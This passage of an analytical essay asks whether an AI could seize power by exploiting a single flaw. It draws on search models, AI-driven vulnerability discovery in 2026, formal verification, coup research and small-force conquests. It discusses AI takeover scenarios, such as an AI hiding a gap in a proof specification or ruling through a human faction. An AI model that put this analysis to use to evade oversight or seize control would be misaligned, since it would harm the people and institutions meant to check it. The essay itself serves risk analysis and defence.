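If 90% of the options are productive, a searcher with a skill of 0.9 succeeds on 99% of its tests and one with a skill of 0.1 succeeds on 91%, so the better searcher is only 1.09 times as fast. If one option in 1,000 is productive, the success rates are about 90% and 10%, and the better searcher is 8.9 times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9/0.1), however rare the productive options become.

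Luuk also simulated searches in which some discoveries open up further options. With the same two skill levels, the better searcher finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. In a simulated digital setting, adding compulsory authorization delays at ten important points reduced its advantage from 8.6 times as fast to a still large 2.8. Luuk concludes that such delays slow a very intelligent agent disproportionately. This is true relative to its original speed, but the better searcher lost less time in absolute terms, about 41 time units compared with 56 for the worse one.

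The limit of nine comes mostly from the unrealistic assumption that a searcher with a skill of 0.1 goes straight to a productive option one time in ten, even if only one option in a trillion is productive. Rarer flaws are usually harder to recognize, so a weak searcher's β would fall along with *r*. If the weaker searcher can only guess and one option in a million is productive, a searcher with a skill of 0.9 is about 900,000 times as fast. The cyclic attack on KataGo may have been closer to this case, since years of use by strong players hadn't revealed it.

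The model also assumes that every test takes the same time, whoever runs it, which Luuk identifies as its strongest assumption. This may be reasonable for laboratory experiments, but an AI could test a copy of a program thousands of times while a human expert tests it once. A skilled searcher may also design tests that rule out many options at once, or think of options that weren't on the original list. If failure would expose an attacker, it may have only one test, and the outcome then depends on its chance of being right the first time.

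Even a ninefold advantage can be decisive in a race to find a single flaw. Suppose an attacker with a skill of 0.9 and a defender with a skill of 0.1 each test one option a day, and productive options are very rare. The attacker finds one first about 89% of the time, the defender finds one first about 1% of the time, and otherwise they succeed on the same day. Swapping their skills reverses the odds. The model is therefore little help in predicting whether attackers or defenders will benefit from better AI, which depends on who has it and how quickly defenders can install a repair.

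### Which structure a seizure of power resembles

People who think an AI needs only one flaw to seize power picture society as a weakest-link network, in which losing one target decides the outcome. Barak and Edelman, who think a takeover would require a long campaign, picture something more like a chain of steps. A seizure of power will often combine the two. An intruder may need to get into only one of 100 systems, but then has to turn that access into control of a country.

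An attacker who has a 63% chance of getting into at least one system, and then needs 20 further steps that each work 90% of the time, succeeds less than 8% of the time. With only three further steps, the attacker succeeds 46% of the time. The number of possible ways in matters much less than the number of steps between getting in and gaining lasting control.

The roles can also reverse during the attempt. Plotters who have to hold four sites at once, such as the army headquarters and the main broadcaster, become the side that fails if it loses any one of them. Kovenock and Roberson point out that their results still apply if the players switch roles. If both sides value victory equally and force costs them the same, the plotters hold all four sites only 12.5% of the time. A plot can also be exposed by a single leak. If each of 20 plotters independently has a 95% chance of keeping the secret,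 there is only a 36% chance that all of them do.

This protection depends on loyal forces being able to respond after the first loss. It disappears if they can't reverse that loss, or if the sites share a flaw that lets the attacker take every site at once. An AI working through its own copies might also have fewer potential informers than a human conspiracy, though the copies could share a flaw that defenders might discover.

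Society's targets also belong to many owners, who may not cooperate. *Defense Against An Opportunistic Challenger* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2015) studies a challenger who goes after the weakest of several defenders. Each defender spends heavily to avoid being the weakest, which uses up much of the value of what it is protecting. An alliance raises the defenders' expected profits but makes a successful attack more likely, because they spend less on defence overall. A company that treats security as a cost may welcome that trade-off, but a society trying to prevent an irreversible takeover should not.

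The weakest-link picture applies only if losing a particular target would decide the outcome, so showing that society has many vulnerable parts isn't enough. The chain picture, in which an attacker must complete a series of steps, depends on evidence that each step is necessary, that the steps tend to fail independently, and that the attacker can't try again without being noticed. An AI that can practice on copies of a system and retry unnoticed would weaken that last assumption most in computer networks and least where a step requires officials or soldiers to cooperate openly.

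## What the search for software flaws shows

Researchers have rarely measured how hard it is to find a government's weaknesses, but they have often measured this for software. A web browser or an operating system has millions of lines of code, and nobody can check every way it might run. Attackers and defenders both search this code for flaws, and defenders publish much of what they find, usually in an international catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A *zero-day* is a flaw that the people responsible for fixing it don't yet know about.

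### How long flaws used to last

Before people used AI to look for them, flaws survived for years even in carefully maintained software. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined seven and a half years of flaw reports for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found that 62% of the flaws reported in that time had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws became rarer over the years, which suggests that fewer were left, but half of these flaws lasted at least 2.6 years.

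Some governments and criminals keep zero-days secret for later use. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for such flaws. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, and in a typical year outsiders found and published about 5.7% of them. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of flaws in browsers and other software and found a higher rate of rediscovery, 15% to 20% a year. The flaws in RAND's sample may have been harder to find than most.

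Defenders gain more from searching when the rate of rediscovery is higher. An attacker with 20 secret flaws loses about one a year at RAND's rate and three or four at the higher rate. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that searching does little to disarm attackers, because defenders rarely find the flaws that attackers hold.

Rediscovery also gives a rough idea of how many flaws exist. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and a second team independently finds 50, five of which the first team also found. The first team found a tenth of the second team's flaws, which suggests that its 100 flaws are about a tenth of all the flaws, for a total of around 1,000. If both teams tend to look in the same places, the true total is higher.

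### What AI has found

A contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in 2025 provides an early measure of the cost of automated search. Automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, according to SecurityPal (2026). By DARPA's count, they found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

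In early 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues spent two weeks using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for flaws (*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, 2026). They sent 112 findings to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, and 22 were security flaws (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025.

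A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more flaws in time for a single Firefox release. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. The flaws AI found around this time included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

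Mozilla credits better search methods as well as better models. In its early experiments, models only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful. The newer system writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, and discards any that the test doesn't reproduce.

Few projects can fix flaws as quickly as Mozilla. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organizations use Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic also searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and which often rely on volunteers. The table compares the open-source results on two dates, using figures from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*,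 and from the November version of the dashboard (Anthropic (2026)).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

By November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. The severity of the flaws is less certain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, also questions the share that Anthropic counts as real. But even if half the ratings are too high, AI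 has found serious flaws much faster than people did before.

Repair is now the bottleneck. In May, Anthropic put the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can only include finished repairs. Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more repairs. At that pace, repairing the 4,458 flaws that were still open would take almost four years. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

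These figures make repair look slower than it is, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every repair and companies fix their own code faster. Customers of Anthropic's security tool repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AI can also write repairs, but they aren't yet reliable. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a co-author of a study that tested them.

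### What attackers have done with the flaws

Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the CVE catalog gained more than 100,000 flaws between January and mid-November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. AI is one reason, but APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions cleared backlogs, the growth of software, and new attention to neglected projects. Many of the additional flaws may be minor, since Trend Micro (2026) found that the share rated critical has roughly halved.

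Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) puts the share at about 1.4%, with no sign of change. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI in the first half of the year, or 1.3%. CyberScoop's conclusion that the threat level hasn't changed may be true of the risk from each flaw, but if the number of flaws doubles and the exploited share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

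Google's separate count of exploited flaws also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 from January to August 2026, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate (Greig 2026, *Google*). Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers exploiting published flaws sooner, not to a surge in zero-days. In one case, a security company's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups had joined within a week.

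A repair can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program may reveal the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, so projects have to release repairs faster. Attackers who work this way don't need to search for unknown flaws, but they depend on victims who haven't yet installed the repair.

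### When more searching helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both search more. In their model, a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. The defender repairs everything it finds, so only the flaws it misses are useful to the attacker. As long as neither side has found every flaw, the average number of useful flaws is

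$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

The table shows the result for a system with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Average number that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, extra searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in a model of invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its front line but a large enough one can cover all of it.

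In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds even if discoveries are correlated or effort brings diminishing returns. Correlation helps the defender, which may matter if both sides use similar AI models. Discoveries already overlap to some extent. In Anthropic's records, Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

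The 2026 data conflict most clearly with the assumption that defenders repair whatever they find. Suppose they repair only a share *f* of their finds before the attacker strikes. The formula becomes

$$E[S] = A\left(1 - \frac{fD}{N}\right)$$

If both sides search equally hard, the attacker's total now peaks when each has found *N*/(2*f*) flaws. When *f* is below one half, this number is greater than *N*, so neither side can reach the peak and more searching always helps the attacker. At the 12% repair rate for Anthropic's open-source reports, if both sides found all 100 flaws, the attacker could still use 88 of them. The 12% is a snapshot that includes many recent reports, so the final share should be higher. Firefox is much closer to the original model, because Mozilla repaired all 271 flaws in a single release.

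*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly points out that the model's reassuring second phase depends on companies investing in defence. A hospital that can't afford to update its computers benefits little when someone else finds and repairs a flaw.

Google's data can't show which phase the world is in, because the model counts zero-days, while most of the recent increase in exploitation involves flaws that defenders already knew about. The low rediscovery rates from before AI suggest that both sides had found only a small part of the flaws, which would put them in the first phase. AI may have moved some projects a long way toward the second.

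The model's average can also hide a danger. If a system has 1,000 flaws and both sides find 99% of them, the attacker still has about ten that the defender missed, and one might be enough. But Mozilla says a single serious flaw usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because the browser isolates the parts that handle web pages. Attackers generally have to combine several flaws, so each additional layer lowers their chances.

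### Whether the flaws will run out

Mozilla argues that well-structured software will eventually run out of zero-days, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, also expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, after a period of greater risk (*Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, 2026).

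A single version of a program has a finite number of flaws, and defenders can remove many at once by changing the program's design. After researchers found several similar ways to break out of Firefox's isolation, Mozilla made a change that blocked the whole approach. AI models that later searched the browser for flaws tried that approach many times and failed.

But it is hard to tell when almost all the flaws have been found. A team that had relied on Claude Opus 4.6 might have thought Firefox had few left, but Mythos Preview then found another 271. Mozilla says it hasn't found every hidden flaw in Firefox.

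Programmers also add new flaws. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) warns that AI coding tools are adding to the backlog of security work. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) advises organizations to base their plans on the growth in the number of software products, which creates more work for them than the number of flaws does. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, first appeared in late 2025. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, listed 495 CVE entries for it in the first half of 2026.

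In a simple model where defenders find and repair a share *s* of the remaining flaws each month and programmers add *g* new ones, the number of flaws settles at about *g*/*s*. OpenBSD's median of 2.6 years implies an *s* of about 2.2%. With ten new flaws a month, the total would settle at about 450. Searching and repairing ten times as fast would reduce it to about 45, or to about 230 if AI-written code also brought in five times as many new flaws.

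Easier search can therefore greatly reduce the number of flaws without ever eliminating them. It also shortens the time an attacker can rely on any one flaw. At the faster rate, half of the flaws would be gone in about three months, so a stockpile of them would quickly lose its value. Some defenders are speeding up their repairs. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle. The danger is greatest in old software that nobody maintains, because AI makes its flaws easier to find but no one repairs them.

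### Proof as a defence

Defenders can also try to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. In *formal verification*, they write a *specification*, a mathematical description of what the program should do, and prove that the code meets it for every possible input. A separate program checks each step of the proof. Proving an arbitrary system safe can be intractable, but programmers can write code so that it is easier to verify, and rewrite any part that is too hard to verify.

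The best-known example is seL4, the core, or kernel, of an operating system. *seL4* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, describes its verification. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took roughly 11 person-years, plus another nine for general tools and methods. Many of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found let a program write to memory outside the area set aside for it. The proof rules out all such errors in seL4's C code, which searching for them and finding none cannot do.

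The guarantee is limited by the specification and its assumptions. The original proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. A proof about C code can't rule out a flaw like Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, which let programs on many Intel processors read memory they shouldn't have been able to see. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. The bugs came from faulty assumptions about other software, mistakes in specifications, and problems with the verification tools.

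A specification may also permit something harmful. If it allows an administrator to copy every file, a proof that the software meets the specification won't stop a bribed administrator from copying them for an attacker.

Such proofs used to take so much labor that they were confined to small programs. At seL4's rate, verifying ten million lines of code would take more than 12,000 person-years, and probably longer, since the parts of large programs interact more. AI has greatly reduced the labor of writing computer-checked proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under the direction of one researcher. In October, AI agents at Axiom Math finished a checked version of the classification of finite simple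 groups after 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

This suggests that writing proofs may soon stop being the main obstacle to verifying large programs. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so mathematicians can easily confirm that the agents proved the right statement. But a specification for a web browser would have to describe how it handles text, video, passwords and thousands of other details, and someone would have to decide whether the specification describes what users need. Much existing code would also need rewriting, because no one can prove a program correct if it has a flaw.

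AI could also help write specifications, but defenders would then have to check its work or trust it. An AI that wanted to leave itself an opening could prove a program correct against a specification with a gap in it. So people would do best to start with short specifications they can read, such as "this program never sends the key over the network", and to verify the parts of a system that protect everything else.

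### Getting in without taking control

Even a valuable flaw may give an attacker only temporary access to one system. Three cases from late 2026 show the difference between getting into a system, disrupting it, and controlling an organization.

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft supports the view that attackers can gain a great deal without outplaying every defender. But it took a long campaign and gave the attackers money, not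 control of the company. Money can buy help for a later attempt to seize power, but it doesn't remove the people who would resist.

The security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems much faster. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents entered through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral says they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no source code, conversations or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

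The intrusion shows that AI agents can quickly get into a company that employs many security experts. It is weaker evidence that the company's most valuable assets were safe, because Cathedral's researchers were looking for flaws to report, and a hostile intruder might have stayed hidden and kept going.

Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. Hendrix and Faler see signs that the rush to repair flaws is breaking systems. The strongest evidence is the NSA's outage, which the director of national intelligence attributed to such repairs, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

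These outages caused more visible disruption than many attacks do, yet nobody gained power from them. Someone planning a takeover would have to exploit the confusion, for example by stopping loyal officials from communicating while other people occupied their offices. The outages also show that defenders can't simply hurry repairs to give attackers less time, because a rushed repair can shut down the system it is meant to protect.

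### Why institutions are harder to test

Anyone with a copy of Firefox can run thousands of tests on it in private, as researchers did with KataGo, and standard tools immediately detect many kinds of memory errors. A plotter can't test a ministry this way. Someone who studies a general's speeches and career is more like Mozilla's early models, which only read code, and may think of many plausible approaches without knowing which would work.

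Some parts of an institution are easier to test, however. A failed sham job interview reveals little about the attacker, who can try it again with many other employees. An attacker can also buy the software an agency uses, or study an AI system that advises it. The more an institution relies on systems that outsiders can copy, the more its weaknesses resemble software flaws.

Software is easier to repair, though, because all of its users run the same code. One repair can protect millions of computers, while a lesson that one government office learns may spread slowly to the others.

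People can respond in ways that a program can't. Google found a zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI and planned to use on a large scale, and finding it first may have prevented the attack. Officials who suspect an intrusion can go back to paper before anyone has identified the flaw, but first they have to recognize that an attack is under way. After the November outages, officials and companies had to work out whether separate failures had a common cause, and an attacker could use such a period of doubt to get further.

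## What coups and conquests show

Nobody can practice on a copy of a government, but political scientists and historians have recorded hundreds of attempts to overthrow real ones. About half of openly launched coups succeeded, though probably few of the plotters had planned for every response. Some of the others failed even after the plotters captured the people or places that seemed to matter most.

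### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The definition excludes popular uprisings, foreign invasions, and leaders who give themselves extra powers.

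Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of the attempts (49.7%) succeeded. *Coups and regimes* lists 491 attempts and 245 successes (49.9%) as of October 2024. Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions would follow, so these totals may change.

Coups have become rarer since the mid-1960s, when there were as many as 12 successful ones in a year. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010. The success rate hasn't fallen in the same way. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded.

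A success rate of one half makes coups look easier than they are. Attempts occurred in only about 4% of the more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, which suggests that plotters mostly act when their chances look good. Powell and Thyne also exclude plots that never led to open action, because news media often miss them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a rival dataset that covers 1945 to early 2026, includes such plots. It lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Plotters succeeded in 54% of the cases where they acted, but in only 41% of all cases if conspiracies count as failures. Counting plots that went undiscovered because the plotters gave up would lower the rate further.

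### Backing the expected winner

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats coups as *coordination games*, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. An officer who backs the losing side may go to prison or die, so each officer tries to guess which side the rest will join. Other researchers had treated coups like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, which the more popular side wins.

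Suppose two commanders, A and B, control the troops around a capital, and both prefer the government to the plotters. If both stay loyal, the coup fails and each gets a payoff of 3. If both join the coup, it succeeds and each gets 1. If they choose different sides, their troops fight and each gets −5.

| | B stays loyal | B joins the coup |
|---|---|---|
| A stays loyal | 3 each | −5 each |
| A joins the coup | −5 each | 1 each |

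Both staying loyal is an equilibrium, and so is both joining the coup, even though both commanders like it less. What A does depends on *q*, the probability that A assigns to B joining:

$$\text{stay loyal: } 3(1-q) - 5q = 3 - 8q \qquad\qquad \text{join: } q - 5(1-q) = 6q - 5$$

Joining is better for A if *q* is above 8/14, or about 57%. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will join, staying loyal is worth 0.6 on average and joining is worth −3.2. If the plotters then announce on the radio that the whole army supports them, each commander might raise their estimate of the chance that the other will join to 70%. Staying loyal would then be worth −2.6 and joining −0.8, so both commanders would join and the coup would succeed, even though the announcement was false when the plotters made it.

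The commanders' political opinions matter much less than their fear of ending up on different sides. If they didn't care who governed and got a payoff of 1 from either peaceful outcome, they would join at any *q* above 50%. Preferring the government raises that threshold by only seven percentage points.

This explains why plotters so often head for the main radio station. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes Singh's argument that they try to convince soldiers that almost everyone in the military supports the coup and that any resistance is minor. A broadcast is especially useful because each officer knows that the others have heard it too. The plotters need enough officers to share the expectation that the military will back the coup, but they don't have to work out how every unit would respond to every move.

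Seizing power still takes judgment. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, political scientist Beth Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge, mentions Singh's example of Hugo Chávez, whose coup attempt in Venezuela had widespread support but failed after the plotters sent a garbled message.

Rabinowitz also doubts some of Singh's evidence. In Ghana in 1967, plotters created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from resisting, but loyal mid-level officers then arrested the plotters. An unpopular government may also make it easier for plotters both to spread a convincing message and to win, in which case the message isn't the cause. Singh finds that coups by lower-ranking soldiers usually fail, but this has two explanations, since generals can shape expectations through the normal chain of command and also control more troops.

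### A few decisive points

The strategist Edward Luttwak had given a different account in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, first published in the late 1960s. In a passage quoted in *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), Luttwak describes plotters who infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to cut the government off from the rest. This is close to the idea that an attacker needs only to find a flaw.

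Time's *How to Seize a Country* describes how plotters identify every force that could stop the coup and neutralize each one beforehand, often with little effort. One bribed technician can silence a radio station or an airport control tower, and a few trucks parked on a runway can stop troops from landing. Plotters can also try to recruit competent officers who have been passed over for promotion. The average coup takes about 13 hours once it is under way.

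Whether a coup can work depends on the kind of state. The Kirkus review of *Coup d'Etat* lists Luttwak's preconditions, including a poor economy, a centralized government, and politics that only a few people take part in. Where power is spread among many institutions, capturing any one of them is less likely to decide the outcome.

Luttwak applied this approach to Turkey's failed coup of July 15, 2016, in *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed* (2016). The first rule he gives is to seize the head of the government, and the second is to immobilize any tanks, helicopters and jets outside the plot. The plotters did neither. They occupied the state broadcaster and CNN Türk, but MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016) notes that they failed to shut down broadcasting and the internet as a whole. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached his supporters through a FaceTime call.

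The Council on Foreign Relations' *Where the Turkish Military Fails, Egypt's Succeeds* compares this failure with the Egyptian army's removal of President Mohammed Morsi in July 2013. Crowds celebrated the coup in Egypt but were outraged by the attempt in Turkey. The Turkish plotters were only a faction of the army, whereas the defence minister led the Egyptian coup, so Egyptian officers had little reason to wonder which side the rest of the army would choose.

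Luck also played a part in Turkey. According to DW's *Coup failure*, the outcome might have been quite different if the helicopter team sent after Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes earlier. The case is hard to use as a test because capturing him would have both satisfied Luttwak's first rule and changed what every undecided officer expected.

### Losing with the government in hand

Coup attempts in which plotters captured the country's leaders help to distinguish between the two accounts. On February 23, 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 armed Civil Guards into the lower house of Spain's parliament during a vote on a new prime minister. They took almost all of the country's political leaders hostage, including the cabinet. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets, and in Madrid soldiers occupied the state broadcaster for part of the evening.

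The plotters had told other officers that King Juan Carlos supported them. The king, who was commander-in-chief and still free, phoned the regional commanders to deny it. Shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the military to defend the constitution. Junior ministers had meanwhile formed a temporary government, and police had surrounded the parliament.

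The plotters also disagreed. General Alfonso Armada came to the parliament with a plan for a coalition government that he would lead, but Tejero refused to accept one that included socialists and communists. Tejero surrendered around noon the next day.

The Soviet plotters of August 1991 started from an even stronger position. They included the vice president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers, and the head of the KGB, the state security service. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, cut his telephone lines, and sent tanks into Moscow. Rabinowitz calls the failure a puzzle because the military's top leaders supported the coup.

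The plotters didn't arrest Boris Yeltsin, who was president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called the coup illegal, and the plotters' own television news showed it. The vice president, Gennady Yanayev, had visibly shaking hands at a press conference. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the parliament, some tank crews changed sides, and the officers who were supposed to storm the building held back. The defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow on August 21. Powell and Thyne count the attempt as a failure because the plotters deposed Gorbachev for only three days.

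These cases fit Singh's account better than a simple version of Luttwak's. The plotters held the people who ran the state, but soldiers could still see another authority to obey and had reason to think others would obey it. In both countries, the defence depended on a credible leader whom the plotters couldn't silence. The defenders didn't have to solve a large game either; the king, for example, changed the outcome mainly with telephone calls and a short speech.

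Luttwak could reply that the plotters missed a decisive point. That is true, but it is true of any failed coup, and the missed point is much easier to identify afterward. Before the coup, Yeltsin was one of many politicians who might have resisted. The plotters needed to silence every credible rival at once, so they had become the side that loses if it misses a single target.

Niger's capital has been the site of both a successful coup and a failed one. In July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who led the presidential guard, had his men detain President Mohamed Bazoum. The army's leaders endorsed the coup the next day, saying they wanted to avoid bloodshed between the security forces. On August 29, 2026, Tchiani himself faced a coup attempt, which allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls the most significant challenge to his rule so far.

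The 2026 mutineers reached several of the classic targets. They seized an air base, and soldiers blocked access to the presidential palace and to state television, which went off the air for just over an hour. But according to sources cited in Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026), the presidential guard kept them out of the palace and retook the base with Russian help. State television then showed soldiers surrendering with their hands up, as allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) reports. Any undecided unit could see from those pictures which side was winning. Force mattered too, since the guard had to fight for the base.

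### Taking power and keeping it

The seven-day rule is useful for counting coups, but a week is a short time to hold power. By Quinlivan's count, Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, or about one every year and a half, with three in 1949 alone. The typical winner soon lost power to someone who exploited the same weakness. A successful coup doesn't fix the weakness that made it possible, and it shows other officers that the method works.

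Hafez al-Asad, who won the last of these coups in November 1970, did repair it. Quinlivan describes how the rulers of Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia made coups much harder:

- They gave the most sensitive posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler.
- They built a second armed force to balance the regular army.
- They created several security agencies that watched the army and one another, each with its own line to the leadership.

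The rulers spent heavily on these arrangements and also encouraged professional skill in the regular army. Quinlivan believes they adapted the tools that had brought them to power through trial and error rather than following a master plan. In 1999, Asad and Saddam Hussein were both still in office. A foreword to Luttwak's handbook had suggested that governments might learn how to anticipate coups from it.

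This is strong evidence that an adaptive defender can close an opening that attackers have used many times. But closing it took years, and the defenders who benefited were mostly earlier attackers. The measures also weakened the armies against foreign enemies. They did not protect the Asad family from every kind of attack, and a rebel offensive rather than a coup removed Hafez's son Bashar from power in December 2024.

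### Small forces and large empires

Coup plotters begin inside the state they want to control. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looks for cases where the attackers were outsiders with far fewer resources than their targets:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, fled the capital with heavy losses, and conquered it in 1521 with the help of local allies.
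- Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers during a civil war. He captured the emperor at their first meeting and ruled through him and later puppets.
- Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the years after 1506, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of earlier conquests while their opponents had never faced anything similar. He concludes that an AI might take over without overwhelming technology or a large share of the world's resources. It might advise one human faction, help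 that faction win, and end up as the real ruler.

The cases support the view that attackers don't need a complete plan. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed. According to HistoryNet, he misread his early victories over a Maya army made up mostly of conscripted commoners, overestimated his Totonac allies, and underestimated the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans, who later became his most important allies, surprised him by fighting back when they first met. He improvised and survived several mistakes, any of which might have ended the expedition.

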